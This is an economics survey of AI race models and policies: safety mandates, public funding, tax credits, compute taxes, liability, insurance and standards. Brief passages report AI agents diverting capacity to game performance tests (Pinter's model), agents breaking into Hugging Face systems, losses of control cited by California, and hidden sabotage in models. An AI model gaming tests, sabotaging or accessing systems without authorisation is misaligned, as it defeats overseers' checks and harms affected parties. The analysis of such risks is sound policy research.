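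Gan's result also depends on his discount rate of 3 percent a year. At 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would together explain 3 of the 8.3 points instead of 0.75. His common rule maximises only the developers' joint profits, and his hazard externality covers only the losses they impose on each other. Counting the public's losses would make the hazard externality larger and reduce the contest effect's share.

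### Safety rules that leave speed alone

Gan also tested a requirement that every developer spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research instead of 5. With the requirement alone, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Each developer still gains from arriving early, so all three raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the probability of catastrophe to 4.1 percent. Gan concludes that audits alone do not slow the race, and he applies this to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

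The model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up, because it ignores revenue from customers. This lets developers spend 25 percent of their compute on safety and 75 percent on capability research, leaving none for customers. The 4.1 percent depends on a delay of several years. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months and safety stays at the usual 5 percent, the probability is 47 percent. A large safety requirement thus achieves nearly as much in this model as a one-year slowdown.

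Restraint by one developer reduces the risk of catastrophe less than a common rule does. If a single developer cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction only 27 percent as large as under the common rule.

Open publication could slow the race without any limit on speed. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, each developer's research would advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the pace of the common rule, because copying would discourage capability research as it does safety research. In practice, developers publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish.

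### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a contest. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The company in front at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds the winner had played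 Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players tended to respond to Unsafe play with Unsafe play. If the two companies were level and a player had just played Safe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played Unsafe. Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind makes Unsafe play more likely is weaker. When both had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was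 not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices.

The experiment supports the race models only modestly. Every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Unsafe also paid more in every round even apart from the prize, which gave participants a reason to choose it besides winning. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the race models concern disasters that hurt everyone.

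### Whether fear of a shared disaster is enough

Developers would suffer in a catastrophe too, so they may restrain themselves. Ord's unpublished article *AI races* uses a simple model to argue that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because all of them have better options. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement to publish safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mostly about states, argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest.

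In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard rules out racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy now or wait, and even a much larger catastrophe would not deter anyone from deploying now.

The disagreement depends on whether one developer can lower the shared risk by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can, because it alone determines how far the frontier is above the safety threshold. If several developers are close together, another soon overtakes a leader that pauses, and the danger continues. Fear then does less to restrain developers. In either case, fear restrains them only if they believe the risk is high.

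Public statements suggest that at least some developers would prefer a slower race. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other industry leaders supported him. Such a preference would fit their middle range, where both firms prefer pacing but neither can achieve it alone. It would also fit Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which firms may want rules that also bind their rivals.

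Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary pledges. In his model, if developers slowed to the pace a common rule would set, each would gain by speeding up again, so a pledge would not hold. But he assumes that each developer picks one research share and keeps it, so nobody can respond to a broken pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a renewed race can keep developers to a pledge.

If the hazard is in the middle range, a common rule might need little enforcement beyond making each developer's progress visible to the others. If the hazard is in the low range, each developer gains by breaking the rule, so the rule needs penalties. A hazard in the low range can still be dangerous for the public, because it is low only relative to the developers' own profits.

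## Public money for safety research

A government can start funding safety research without an agreement with rival countries, proof that a developer caused harm or a legal definition of a safe model. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), in *Racing to Safety*, argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable", which gives them a chance of being adopted while policymakers in Washington see AI as a race with China.

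Published findings also help developers abroad, whom domestic law does not reach. If researchers find a protection that costs almost nothing to use, even a developer in a hurry has little reason to leave it out. Arbel adds that practices developed with public support could become the standard of "reasonable care" by which courts judge negligence. He concedes that incentives alone may not bring every company up to a high standard.

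### What a lower risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use when writing safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, while American output per person is about $85,000 a year. Jones spreads the $100,000 over 10 to 20 years, which comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year. He excludes future generations from this calculation.

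He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP. That 4 percent was lost economic activity, not a research budget, so the comparison supports slowing AI down as much as it supports grants.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much risk the money would remove is unknown, so Jones assumes it. In his baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The optimum in his model is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the optimum averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. If spending is one-fifth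 as effective as in the baseline, the optimum is zero.

These optima look too high by Jones's own starting figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Removing the entire risk is worth only $100,000 per person, and this programme removes a third of it. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix its units, measuring the value of a life against one year's consumption but the cost of the programme against ten years' income. With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the baseline would return about 40 cents, and optimal spending would be zero.

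The opening calculation still holds despite this problem, and it can show how effective spending would have to be. The table shows this for ten years of US spending, assuming a population of 340 million and no discounting.

| Spending per year | Share of a 1 percent risk it must remove to break even | Share of a 0.1 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| $10 billion | 0.3% | 3% |
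| 1 percent of GDP (about $290 billion) | 8.5% | 85% |
| 5 percent of GDP | 43% | Cannot break even |

Spending $10 billion a year is worthwhile if it lowers a 1 percent risk to 0.997 percent. That is a small reduction, although research that developers ignored would not achieve it. Spending 1 percent of GDP is harder to justify, because it would have to lower the risk to about 0.915 percent. If the risk is larger, the spending has to remove a smaller share of it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, each share in the middle column is a fifth as large.

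The first few billion dollars would probably also go to the most promising projects. There is therefore a good case for spending tens of billions, but a much weaker one for spending the shares of GDP that Jones's model produces.

### What governments and companies spend

Public programmes are far smaller than any item in the table. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies advanced models, and its partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. This research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

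Companies spend more on safety research but disclose little about it. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's estimate that safety received about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. Anthropic called the estimate conservative and noted that some safety research relies more on people than on compute. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* says the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Six percent of that bill, annualized, would be about $2.4 billion, but actual spending on safety compute may well be lower because much of the bill pays for serving customers.

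A 6 percent share leaves about 16 times as much research compute for everything else. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put the industry's imbalance higher, at tens to hundreds of times. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists two more ambitious targets. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, 2025).

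### Grants, prizes and tax credits

Grants pay for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. They suit universities and non-profit institutes, which usually publish what they find and can pursue questions with no commercial use. But their researchers often lack access to the most capable models and the compute to run them, so a programme that relied only on grants would miss problems that appear inside developers' own systems.

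Prizes pay only for results, so the government doesn't have to judge how much of a company's effort was about safety, but it must define success in advance. A prize might work for a method that detects hidden sabotage in a model, because the judges could plant sabotage and see which methods find it. It would work badly for a problem that nobody can yet define. Governments have made a related promise for vaccines, agreeing to buy a product that does not yet exist.

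Tax credits can subsidize safety research by the developers themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a 25 percent credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a publicly available policy on how it handles risk. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

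In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the group's proposal with an invented company that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He treats a quarter of that spending, $10 million, as income exempt from tax. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the exemption would save the company $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of its spending on the research. An ordinary tax credit would save it the full $10 million. Congress would have to specify which it meant, because a 5 percent discount is unlikely to change many spending decisions. Haykel also suggests making the credit refundable or transferable, so that loss-making developers that owe no tax could use it.

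The requirement to exceed last year's spending is meant to keep the public from paying for research that would happen anyway, but it does little at companies that grow as fast as frontier developers. Anthropic's compute spending increases about fourfold a year, by one estimate (You). If safety kept a constant share of it, safety spending would also quadruple, and the company could claim the credit on the full amount without changing its plans. A credit that rewarded an increase in safety's share of the research budget would avoid this.

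Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would combine a research credit with an incentive for consumers to buy secure AI products. They would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and use the money for public safety work. Recovering these benefits would reduce the cost to taxpayers, but the government would have to determine which developers are unsafe.

### When cheaper compute makes AI less safe

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) notes that many governments already subsidise compute. In its model, very high subsidy rates become counterproductive even for consumers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a race model to examine the separate question of whether cheap compute makes AI safer.

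Each developer in the model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Higher performance makes it more likely to win, and a disaster hurts everyone. If a developer uses Xₚ units of compute for performance and Xₛ for safety, it achieves

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how well each scales with compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

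Suppose a subsidy leads a developer to buy c times as much compute for both purposes. Its odds of safety then change by a factor of c^(α − θβ), so cheaper compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β. With α and β both at 0.5, doubling all compute lowers the odds by 16 percent if θ is 1.5 and raises them by 19 percent if θ is 0.5.

Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition holds when identical developers can choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it. They observed this pattern in numerical solutions at many parameter values but did not prove it.

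A general compute subsidy in effect subsidizes both safety and performance. If two identical developers can each cause a disaster, θ is above zero and α is no higher than 0.5, the model's equilibrium conditions imply that cheaper safety compute always raises safety, to a degree that depends on α, and that cheaper performance compute always lowers it, to a degree that depends on θβ. Support tied to safety has only the first effect. Developers still respond with some extra performance work, as in the earlier example of a safety subsidy, but under these conditions that work never cancels the gain in safety.

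Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues mention experiments in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly with size, which would suggest a low θ. But harmless answers from a chatbot are weak evidence about whether developers can control much more capable systems. A government that doesn't know θ is safer tying its support to safety work.

### Backing a single developer

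A government could also favour one developer over the rest. In the same model, making compute somewhat cheaper for one player can lower safety, again unless θ is low. If that player's compute becomes cheap enough, its rivals can hardly compete. It then has no need to hurry and can put much more effort into safety, so the probability of disaster approaches zero. This result assumes that the reward for winning is fixed. A developer that wanted advanced AI soon for its own sake would still give up some safety for speed.

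With smaller subsidies, it is hard to know which developer to help. Suppose one developer thinks safety is difficult and its rival thinks it is easy. Helping the first is reliably better only if their beliefs are very far apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developers differ instead in how bad they expect a disaster to be, it is often better to help the less cautious one, because the more cautious one will cut safety less to keep up.

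Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' cautious public developer would be a special case of backing one player. A government laboratory could be large enough to discourage rivals, and it would have no shareholders seeking a commercial return. If it were small, it might only add another competitor, and in their model, spreading the industry's resources over more developers makes those developers favour speed. A serious attempt would be expensive, since Anthropic's compute bill alone was close to $40 billion a year in autumn 2026. A government that believed it was racing another country might also not be cautious.

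### Who gives up the compute

In the short run, money for compute doesn't create more chips, so extra compute for safety research has to come from another use. Gan asked whether it should come from customers or capability research. He models one developer over the 18-month takeoff period of his race model, again starting with 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. A regulator tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe under two limits. Customers may lose no more than the equivalent of 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in the period, and no stage of progress may arrive more than 12 months late.

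Compute for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking it from capability research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when the chips used for capability research become available, but the delay also gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. The better source depends on how much of the total compute customers could use at the end of that period. If they could use more than 63.5 percent, the compute should come from customers alone, and if they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

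If the extra compute for safety research is taken from customers and the split stays constant, safety's share can rise to about 15 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Using the safety compute early reduces the probability more. In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with over a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. This lowers the probability to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. Early findings protect against more of the danger still ahead, and customers lose less from early cuts because models are weaker and there is less compute to serve them with. If the initial probability is 25 percent instead of 75, it falls to 14 percent. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

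These reductions depend on a regulator who holds capability research at 50 percent. In Gan's race model, developers that had to spend more on safety also raised their capability research. Developers given a grant of safety compute could also raise theirs.

The 63.5 percent threshold is sensitive to Gan's inputs. If capability research takes more than 64 percent of a developer's compute to begin with, slowing it a little causes so little delay that it should always contribute. Anthropic's accounts, which Gan examined, show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 percent. The threshold also depends on how quickly additional services lose their value to customers. It falls to 36.5 percent if they lose none, and rises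 to 240 percent or far more if they lose it quickly. (Above 100 percent, capability research should contribute however much compute customers could use.)

Another important assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one of Gan's tests the danger continues afterwards, and a fixed split with the same service budget leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

### Objections to paying for safety

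Safety research can make AI more capable. Training language models on human ratings, for example, was partly a safety project, and it helped make chatbots commercially useful. Gan tested 13 possible ways safety research could work. In the ten where it doesn't advance capability, a regulator that fixed the split of compute in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best result with full knowledge. In the other three, the shortfall reached 5.9 points under his main assumptions. The regulator could have eliminated that shortfall by learning whether the research advanced capability, but learning whether it was weak would not have reduced the shortfall.

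In Gan's model, the shortfall arises because spillover reduces the delay that safety work causes, so an informed regulator would choose more of it. If developers are racing, spillover could be harmful because it would help them reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Funders can respond by favouring work that adds little to capability, such as monitoring and containment, and by paying someone to measure the spillover before the programme grows.

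Developers can more easily relabel other work as safety research when the definition of safety is broad. The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation covers eight areas, including data privacy, fairness and collaboration between people and AI. These areas are worthwhile, but a developer could fit a good deal of ordinary product work into them. The duty to publish would let outsiders check some of the work, although developers could withhold details for security reasons. A shorter list that covered only severe risks would make relabelling harder.

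Public money may also replace private spending on safety. Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its developer can charge more for a safer one. A subsidy for this kind of safety would partly pay for work the developer would have done anyway. Subsidies for research on harms to third parties would displace less private spending, because no customer pays to prevent those harms. The same paper finds that audits and fines raise safety investment without public funds, but they reduce the profits from using AI and could slow its adoption.

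There may not be enough researchers for a much larger budget. If their number barely grows, new grants mostly raise salaries and move people between employers. More compute could make the existing researchers more productive. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's disbanded team, wrote on resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". AI systems can also do some of the work. At Anthropic, safety research used about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research, roughly twice its share of all research compute. The rest went to other work, so automation also relieves the shortage of capability researchers.

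Safety research is hard to speed up with public money. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the most dangerous period lasts only 18 months, a grant that trains new doctoral students will produce its first results after it ends. Compute and staff for existing teams would help sooner, and Gan's results favour spending early. But some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra money shortens that sequence only a little.

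## Taxes, fines and liability for risk

A government that funds safety research has to judge which research makes AI safer. If it charges developers for harm instead, it can leave that judgement to them. A developer that pays for all the harm it expects to do to others, and judges the danger correctly, will take enough care and look for the cheapest way to do so.

Governments can collect such a charge in advance as a tax, or courts can impose it after an accident as damages. A fine for breaking a safety rule helps enforce a standard, while a fine that grows with the harm works much like damages. Because some accidents are never discovered, a fine for harm must exceed the harm to deter fully. If the authorities discover one accident in four, the fine must be four times the harm.

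The penalties California seeks from OpenAI do not follow this logic. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control in the state's complaint as one violation, penalties of $2,500 per violation would total about $200,000, a small fraction of what OpenAI's own investigation cost. A court may count violations differently, and the state's claim to the profits from the alleged misconduct could be worth much more.

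### Choosing what to tax

The ideal tax base is expected harm, but Faivre and Cen call estimates of expected harm from catastrophes "inherently speculative". Suppose officials agree that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. If they put its chance at 0.01 percent a year, the developer owes $1 billion a year, which it could easily pay. If they put the chance at 1 percent, the developer owes $100 billion a year, which is well over twice what Anthropic was spending on compute in autumn 2026 and might close the developer down.

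Governments are therefore more likely to tax something they can measure, and each option gives developers a way to pay less without becoming safer.

| Tax base | What the tax reaches | How it can miss the harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI services, for example per unit of text processed | Customers' use of released models | Misses training and internal use |
| Purchases of data-centre compute | Training and use | Developers can build their own data centres |
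| Electricity used by data centres | All computing there, including work unrelated to AI | Developers can move computing abroad |
| Profits above a threshold | The largest developers' gains | Safe and dangerous profits cost the same |

A tax on AI services would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its own models. Faivre and Cen recommend taxing closer to production when a model's existence or availability is itself dangerous. But a tax on all training would also apply to companies that adapt an existing model to their own needs, and could discourage them from doing so.

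A tax on compute would fall on dangerous models, which need a lot of it, but it would also make safety research more expensive. In the earlier example with k = 4, suppose that each unit of capability and each unit of safety effort uses one unit of compute, and that the government charges 1 per unit of compute. This doubles the cost of safety effort, so the developer cuts it from 1 to 0.71 per unit of capability. Capability falls from 8 to 6.2, but expected harm rises from 32 to 35 and net social value falls from 8 to 3.4. In this example, no rate of compute tax is better than having no tax.

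Exempting safety research raises net value to 10.5 at the same rate and to 12.5 at a rate of 3, the same as under the best cap on capability. But the government would then have to distinguish safety research from other work, and developers would again gain by relabelling. Faivre and Cen also consider lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, but they warn that a company could score well on the benchmarks while barely reducing the risk.

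A badly targeted tax can still pay for oversight. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A 0.1 percent tax on a compute bill of $40 billion would raise $40 million, four times the Center's maximum share. Faivre and Cen add that Congress can use budget reconciliation to pass tax laws with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

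*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes that developers pay a fee when an intermediary helps them share compute or data. The fee would equal the expected damage from the resulting speed-up, and the revenue would fund alignment research. However, if too much of that research also advances capability, more deals would make the race more dangerous.

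### A charge that helps in one industry and hurts in another

A tax on AI capacity can also have side effects in other industries. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies that install computing capacity and hand it to AI agents. The agents value the company's profits, but also a score they can raise by diverting capacity to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the intended work. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits every company becomes more likely. Each company ignores its own effect on this risk, so companies generally install too much capacity in a model with one industry.

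With two industries, the result depends on which one the government charges. Pinter illustrates this with a final product that combines software and devices. In the numerical example, agents divert 61 percent of AI capacity in software and only 0.25 percent in devices. A charge on AI capacity in devices makes devices scarcer and software relatively plentiful, so the price of software falls. Useful work on software then earns less, and agents there divert more capacity.

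| Small charge on AI capacity in | Change in software capacity | Change in device capacity | Change in total diversion | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

The table gives the change per unit of charge, starting from no charge. Charging software alone works best, but a government that cannot tell the two industries apart would do better to charge both than to guess which one to charge. A small common charge raised welfare in all 27 variants of the example that Pinter tried. However, a common charge of 10 percent of the average marginal cost of installing capacity raised welfare by only as much as a 0.047 percent rise in consumption would.

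These numbers are illustrative, and the harmful effect of taxing devices disappears if buyers can easily replace one product with the other. The example is still a warning against taxing an industry only because it uses a lot of AI.

### When developers underestimate the danger

Liability deters a developer only to the extent that the developer expects to pay damages. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion, which is also the release's value to society, but could do $2 trillion of harm to others. The regulator thinks the chance of that harm is 1 percent, so it expects $20 billion of harm, while the developer thinks the chance is 0.1 percent. Even if the developer were liable for all the harm, it would expect to pay only $2 billion and would release the model. A $20 billion tax charged before release would prevent this, because the tax is based on the regulator's estimate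 of the risk.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why even a tax in advance can fail. In their model, a developer can first release an AI system to a limited number of users, learn about its harms and then decide whether to release it to everyone. The tax works for the final decision. The regulator sets it at zero if it thinks the system is worth releasing, and otherwise taxes away all the revenue.

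The trial is harder to tax correctly. An optimistic developer expects the results to justify a full release, so it values the trial more and wants a larger one. Let Λ be the expected benefit of the information divided by the cost of exposing one more user. Up to a maximum, the number of users in the trial is proportional to

Λ^(1/(1 − α)),

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how the chance of learning something rises with the number of users. If α is 0.5 and the developer's Λ is twice the regulator's, the developer runs a trial four times as large as the regulator would choose.

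The regulator would have to tax optimistic developers more, but it cannot see what they believe. If it asks them, they will claim to be pessimistic to pay less. If it charges everyone the same rate, some trials will generally be too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users in the trial, look at the results, and approve or forbid a full release. In their model this achieves the best outcome, and the regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe. They assume that every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each uses its full allowance. A tax could do the same only if it jumped sharply, for example by confiscating all revenue above the allowed number of users, and it would then effectively be a limit.

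The proposal has important limits. Its outcome is best only according to the regulator's beliefs, so an overly fearful regulator would forbid useful systems. A trial helps only if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. If the developer cannot, for instance because anyone can download the model, the regulator has to permit or forbid the release on the evidence it already has. Requiring approval before release also would not prevent accidents during internal testing.

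### When courts can do the job

Under liability, the government doesn't have to estimate harm in advance, because a court can assess the damage after it happens. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine whether liability works better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay, whether victims would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

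The case for liability is stronger when companies understand their risks better than officials do. AI developers have better access to their own models and records, but they may still misjudge a danger that has never occurred.

Liability is also less expensive to administer, because courts get involved only after harm has occurred, while inspectors must examine careful and careless companies alike. This can save a lot of money when the accidents are ordinary ones. But for a disaster that could cost $10 trillion, inspections costing $1 billion a year would pay for themselves if they lowered its annual probability by 0.01 percentage points.

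Victims are likely to sue only if they can identify who harmed them. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken into its systems. Tracing the source would be harder if criminals had used a copied model, or if systems from several developers had contributed to the damage. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts or surviving victims.

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Regulation can set a minimum level of care where the threat of a lawsuit is weak, and liability can encourage further care where the developer knows more than the regulator.

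### A disaster too large to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might order. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause $10 trillion of harm. Bankruptcy limits its loss to $1 trillion, so it counts only a tenth of the harm. It therefore stops spending on care when another dollar would still prevent ten dollars of harm.

For example, a $2 billion safeguard might lower the chance of the disaster from 1 to 0.9 percent. The safeguard would reduce expected harm by $10 billion but save the developer only $1 billion, so the developer would not buy it. The developer has even less incentive to make a disaster less severe. At a 1 percent risk, halving the damage to $5 trillion would be worth $50 billion to society but nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way.

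Liability may add less than a tenth, because much of a developer's market value consists of expected future profits. If customers left after the disaster or the government shut the company down, its owners would lose those profits even without a lawsuit. The threat of damages can then deter them only to the extent that the company would have wealth left to lose.

A tax in advance avoids part of this problem, because a company that could never pay for a disaster can still pay for a 1 percent risk of one. Guerreiro and colleagues found that damages fail to produce the best outcome when a developer can pay no more than its sales revenue. Taxes in advance still lead to the right decision on full release, but not to the right size of trial. Approval after a trial leads to the right choice on both.

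### Charging for near misses

A catastrophe could cause more damage than an AI developer could pay for, so Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed collecting some of the damages in advance. When a developer's system causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse, a court would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the catastrophe the developer risked.

Suppose a careless practice has a 1 percent chance a year of causing $50 million of damage and a 0.01 percent chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster. Punitive damages of $100 billion for the smaller accident would cost the developer an average of $1 billion a year, which equals the expected annual harm from the disaster. A company worth $1 trillion could pay those damages.

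The court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. If it were ten times less likely, the right sum would be $10 billion instead of $100 billion. American courts would also be constrained by *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), in which the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. For $50 million of damage, that usually means less than $500 million, or under half a percent of the $100 billion in the example.

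Very large penalties would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in itself, but an accident inside a developer's own network might never become public. The method also fails for catastrophes that happen without smaller accidents first.

### Making insurers watch the risk

Weil also favours compulsory liability insurance, which adds an insurer's money to the developer's. If the developer worth $1 trillion had $500 billion of cover, victims of the $10 trillion disaster could collect up to $1.5 trillion. If the premium matched the risk exactly, the developer would take 15 percent of the harm into account instead of 10 percent. The insurer's estimate of the risk would also partly replace the developer's, which would help if the developer was too optimistic.

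If the premium did not depend on the developer's care, the share would stay at 10 percent. The insurance could even be harmful, because the developer would have little financial reason to prevent accidents costing less than $500 billion. Economists call this moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can inspect a company, charge it more for dangerous practices, refuse to cover it or pay for safety research. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and spread better practices, while others have set premiums too low in order to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

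Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers. Markets do little to discourage such accidents, and people are especially prone to misjudge rare disasters. For frontier AI, he favours a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and leads developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. The mandate would forbid developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, since the risk would stay with the developer.

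A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut its prices. A mutual would also make developers share the cost of each other's disasters, giving them a reason to share safety findings and watch one another. The contest effect would remain, because a developer could still gain a lead by cutting safety unless the insurer noticed and raised that developer's premium.

The insurer would have to price a catastrophe that has never happened. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. If nobody offered the required cover at an affordable price, the mandate would effectively ban development. If the government prevented this by promising to pay the largest losses, developers would again consider only part of the harm.

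### What business customers will pay for

Even without a tax or a lawsuit, developers take some of the harm from unsafe AI into account, because business customers will pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives the example of a travel agency whose reputation suffers when its chatbot offers unqualified legal advice. Such customers can also train the model further themselves.

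In the paper's model, competition between such customers generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because a company with safer AI has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Competition increases safety here, unlike in the models of AI races, because the companies choosing the level of safety are themselves harmed when it is too low.

The developer that supplies the AI model may still invest too little. It pays for safety training before it negotiates its fees, so its customers keep part of the gain. For example, suppose $60 million of training would save customers $100 million. If bargaining gives the developer half of that, it recovers only $50 million and does not do the training. A minimum safety requirement would raise investment, but a strict one could drive the developer out of the market. This economic model covers frequent,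 lower-impact errors, not catastrophes.

Under the model's cost formula, a fine and a subsidy can increase a customer's use of safety data equally while having opposite effects on its total costs. Suppose the customer's accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data it uses, and each unit of data costs the same. The customer buys 41 percent more data if a fine doubles its cost per accident or if a subsidy halves the price of data. Its combined cost of accidents and data rises by 41 percent with the fine and falls by 29 percent with the subsidy.

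The two policies therefore make each use of AI equally safe, but the fine discourages use and the subsidy encourages it. As in the earlier example of capability and safety effort, the fine is better if additional use still harms outsiders, and the subsidy may be better if additional use benefits them.

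## Safety standards and audits

A safety standard is a legal requirement on how developers build, test or protect their models. In the earlier example of capability and safety effort, such a requirement did better than a subsidy or a cap on capability, because it acts directly on safety effort and makes the developer pay for it.

A standard does not limit how fast a developer may advance, so racing developers may respond to it by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams can get ahead only by cutting safety, so a standard that required full safety from every team would remove the danger.

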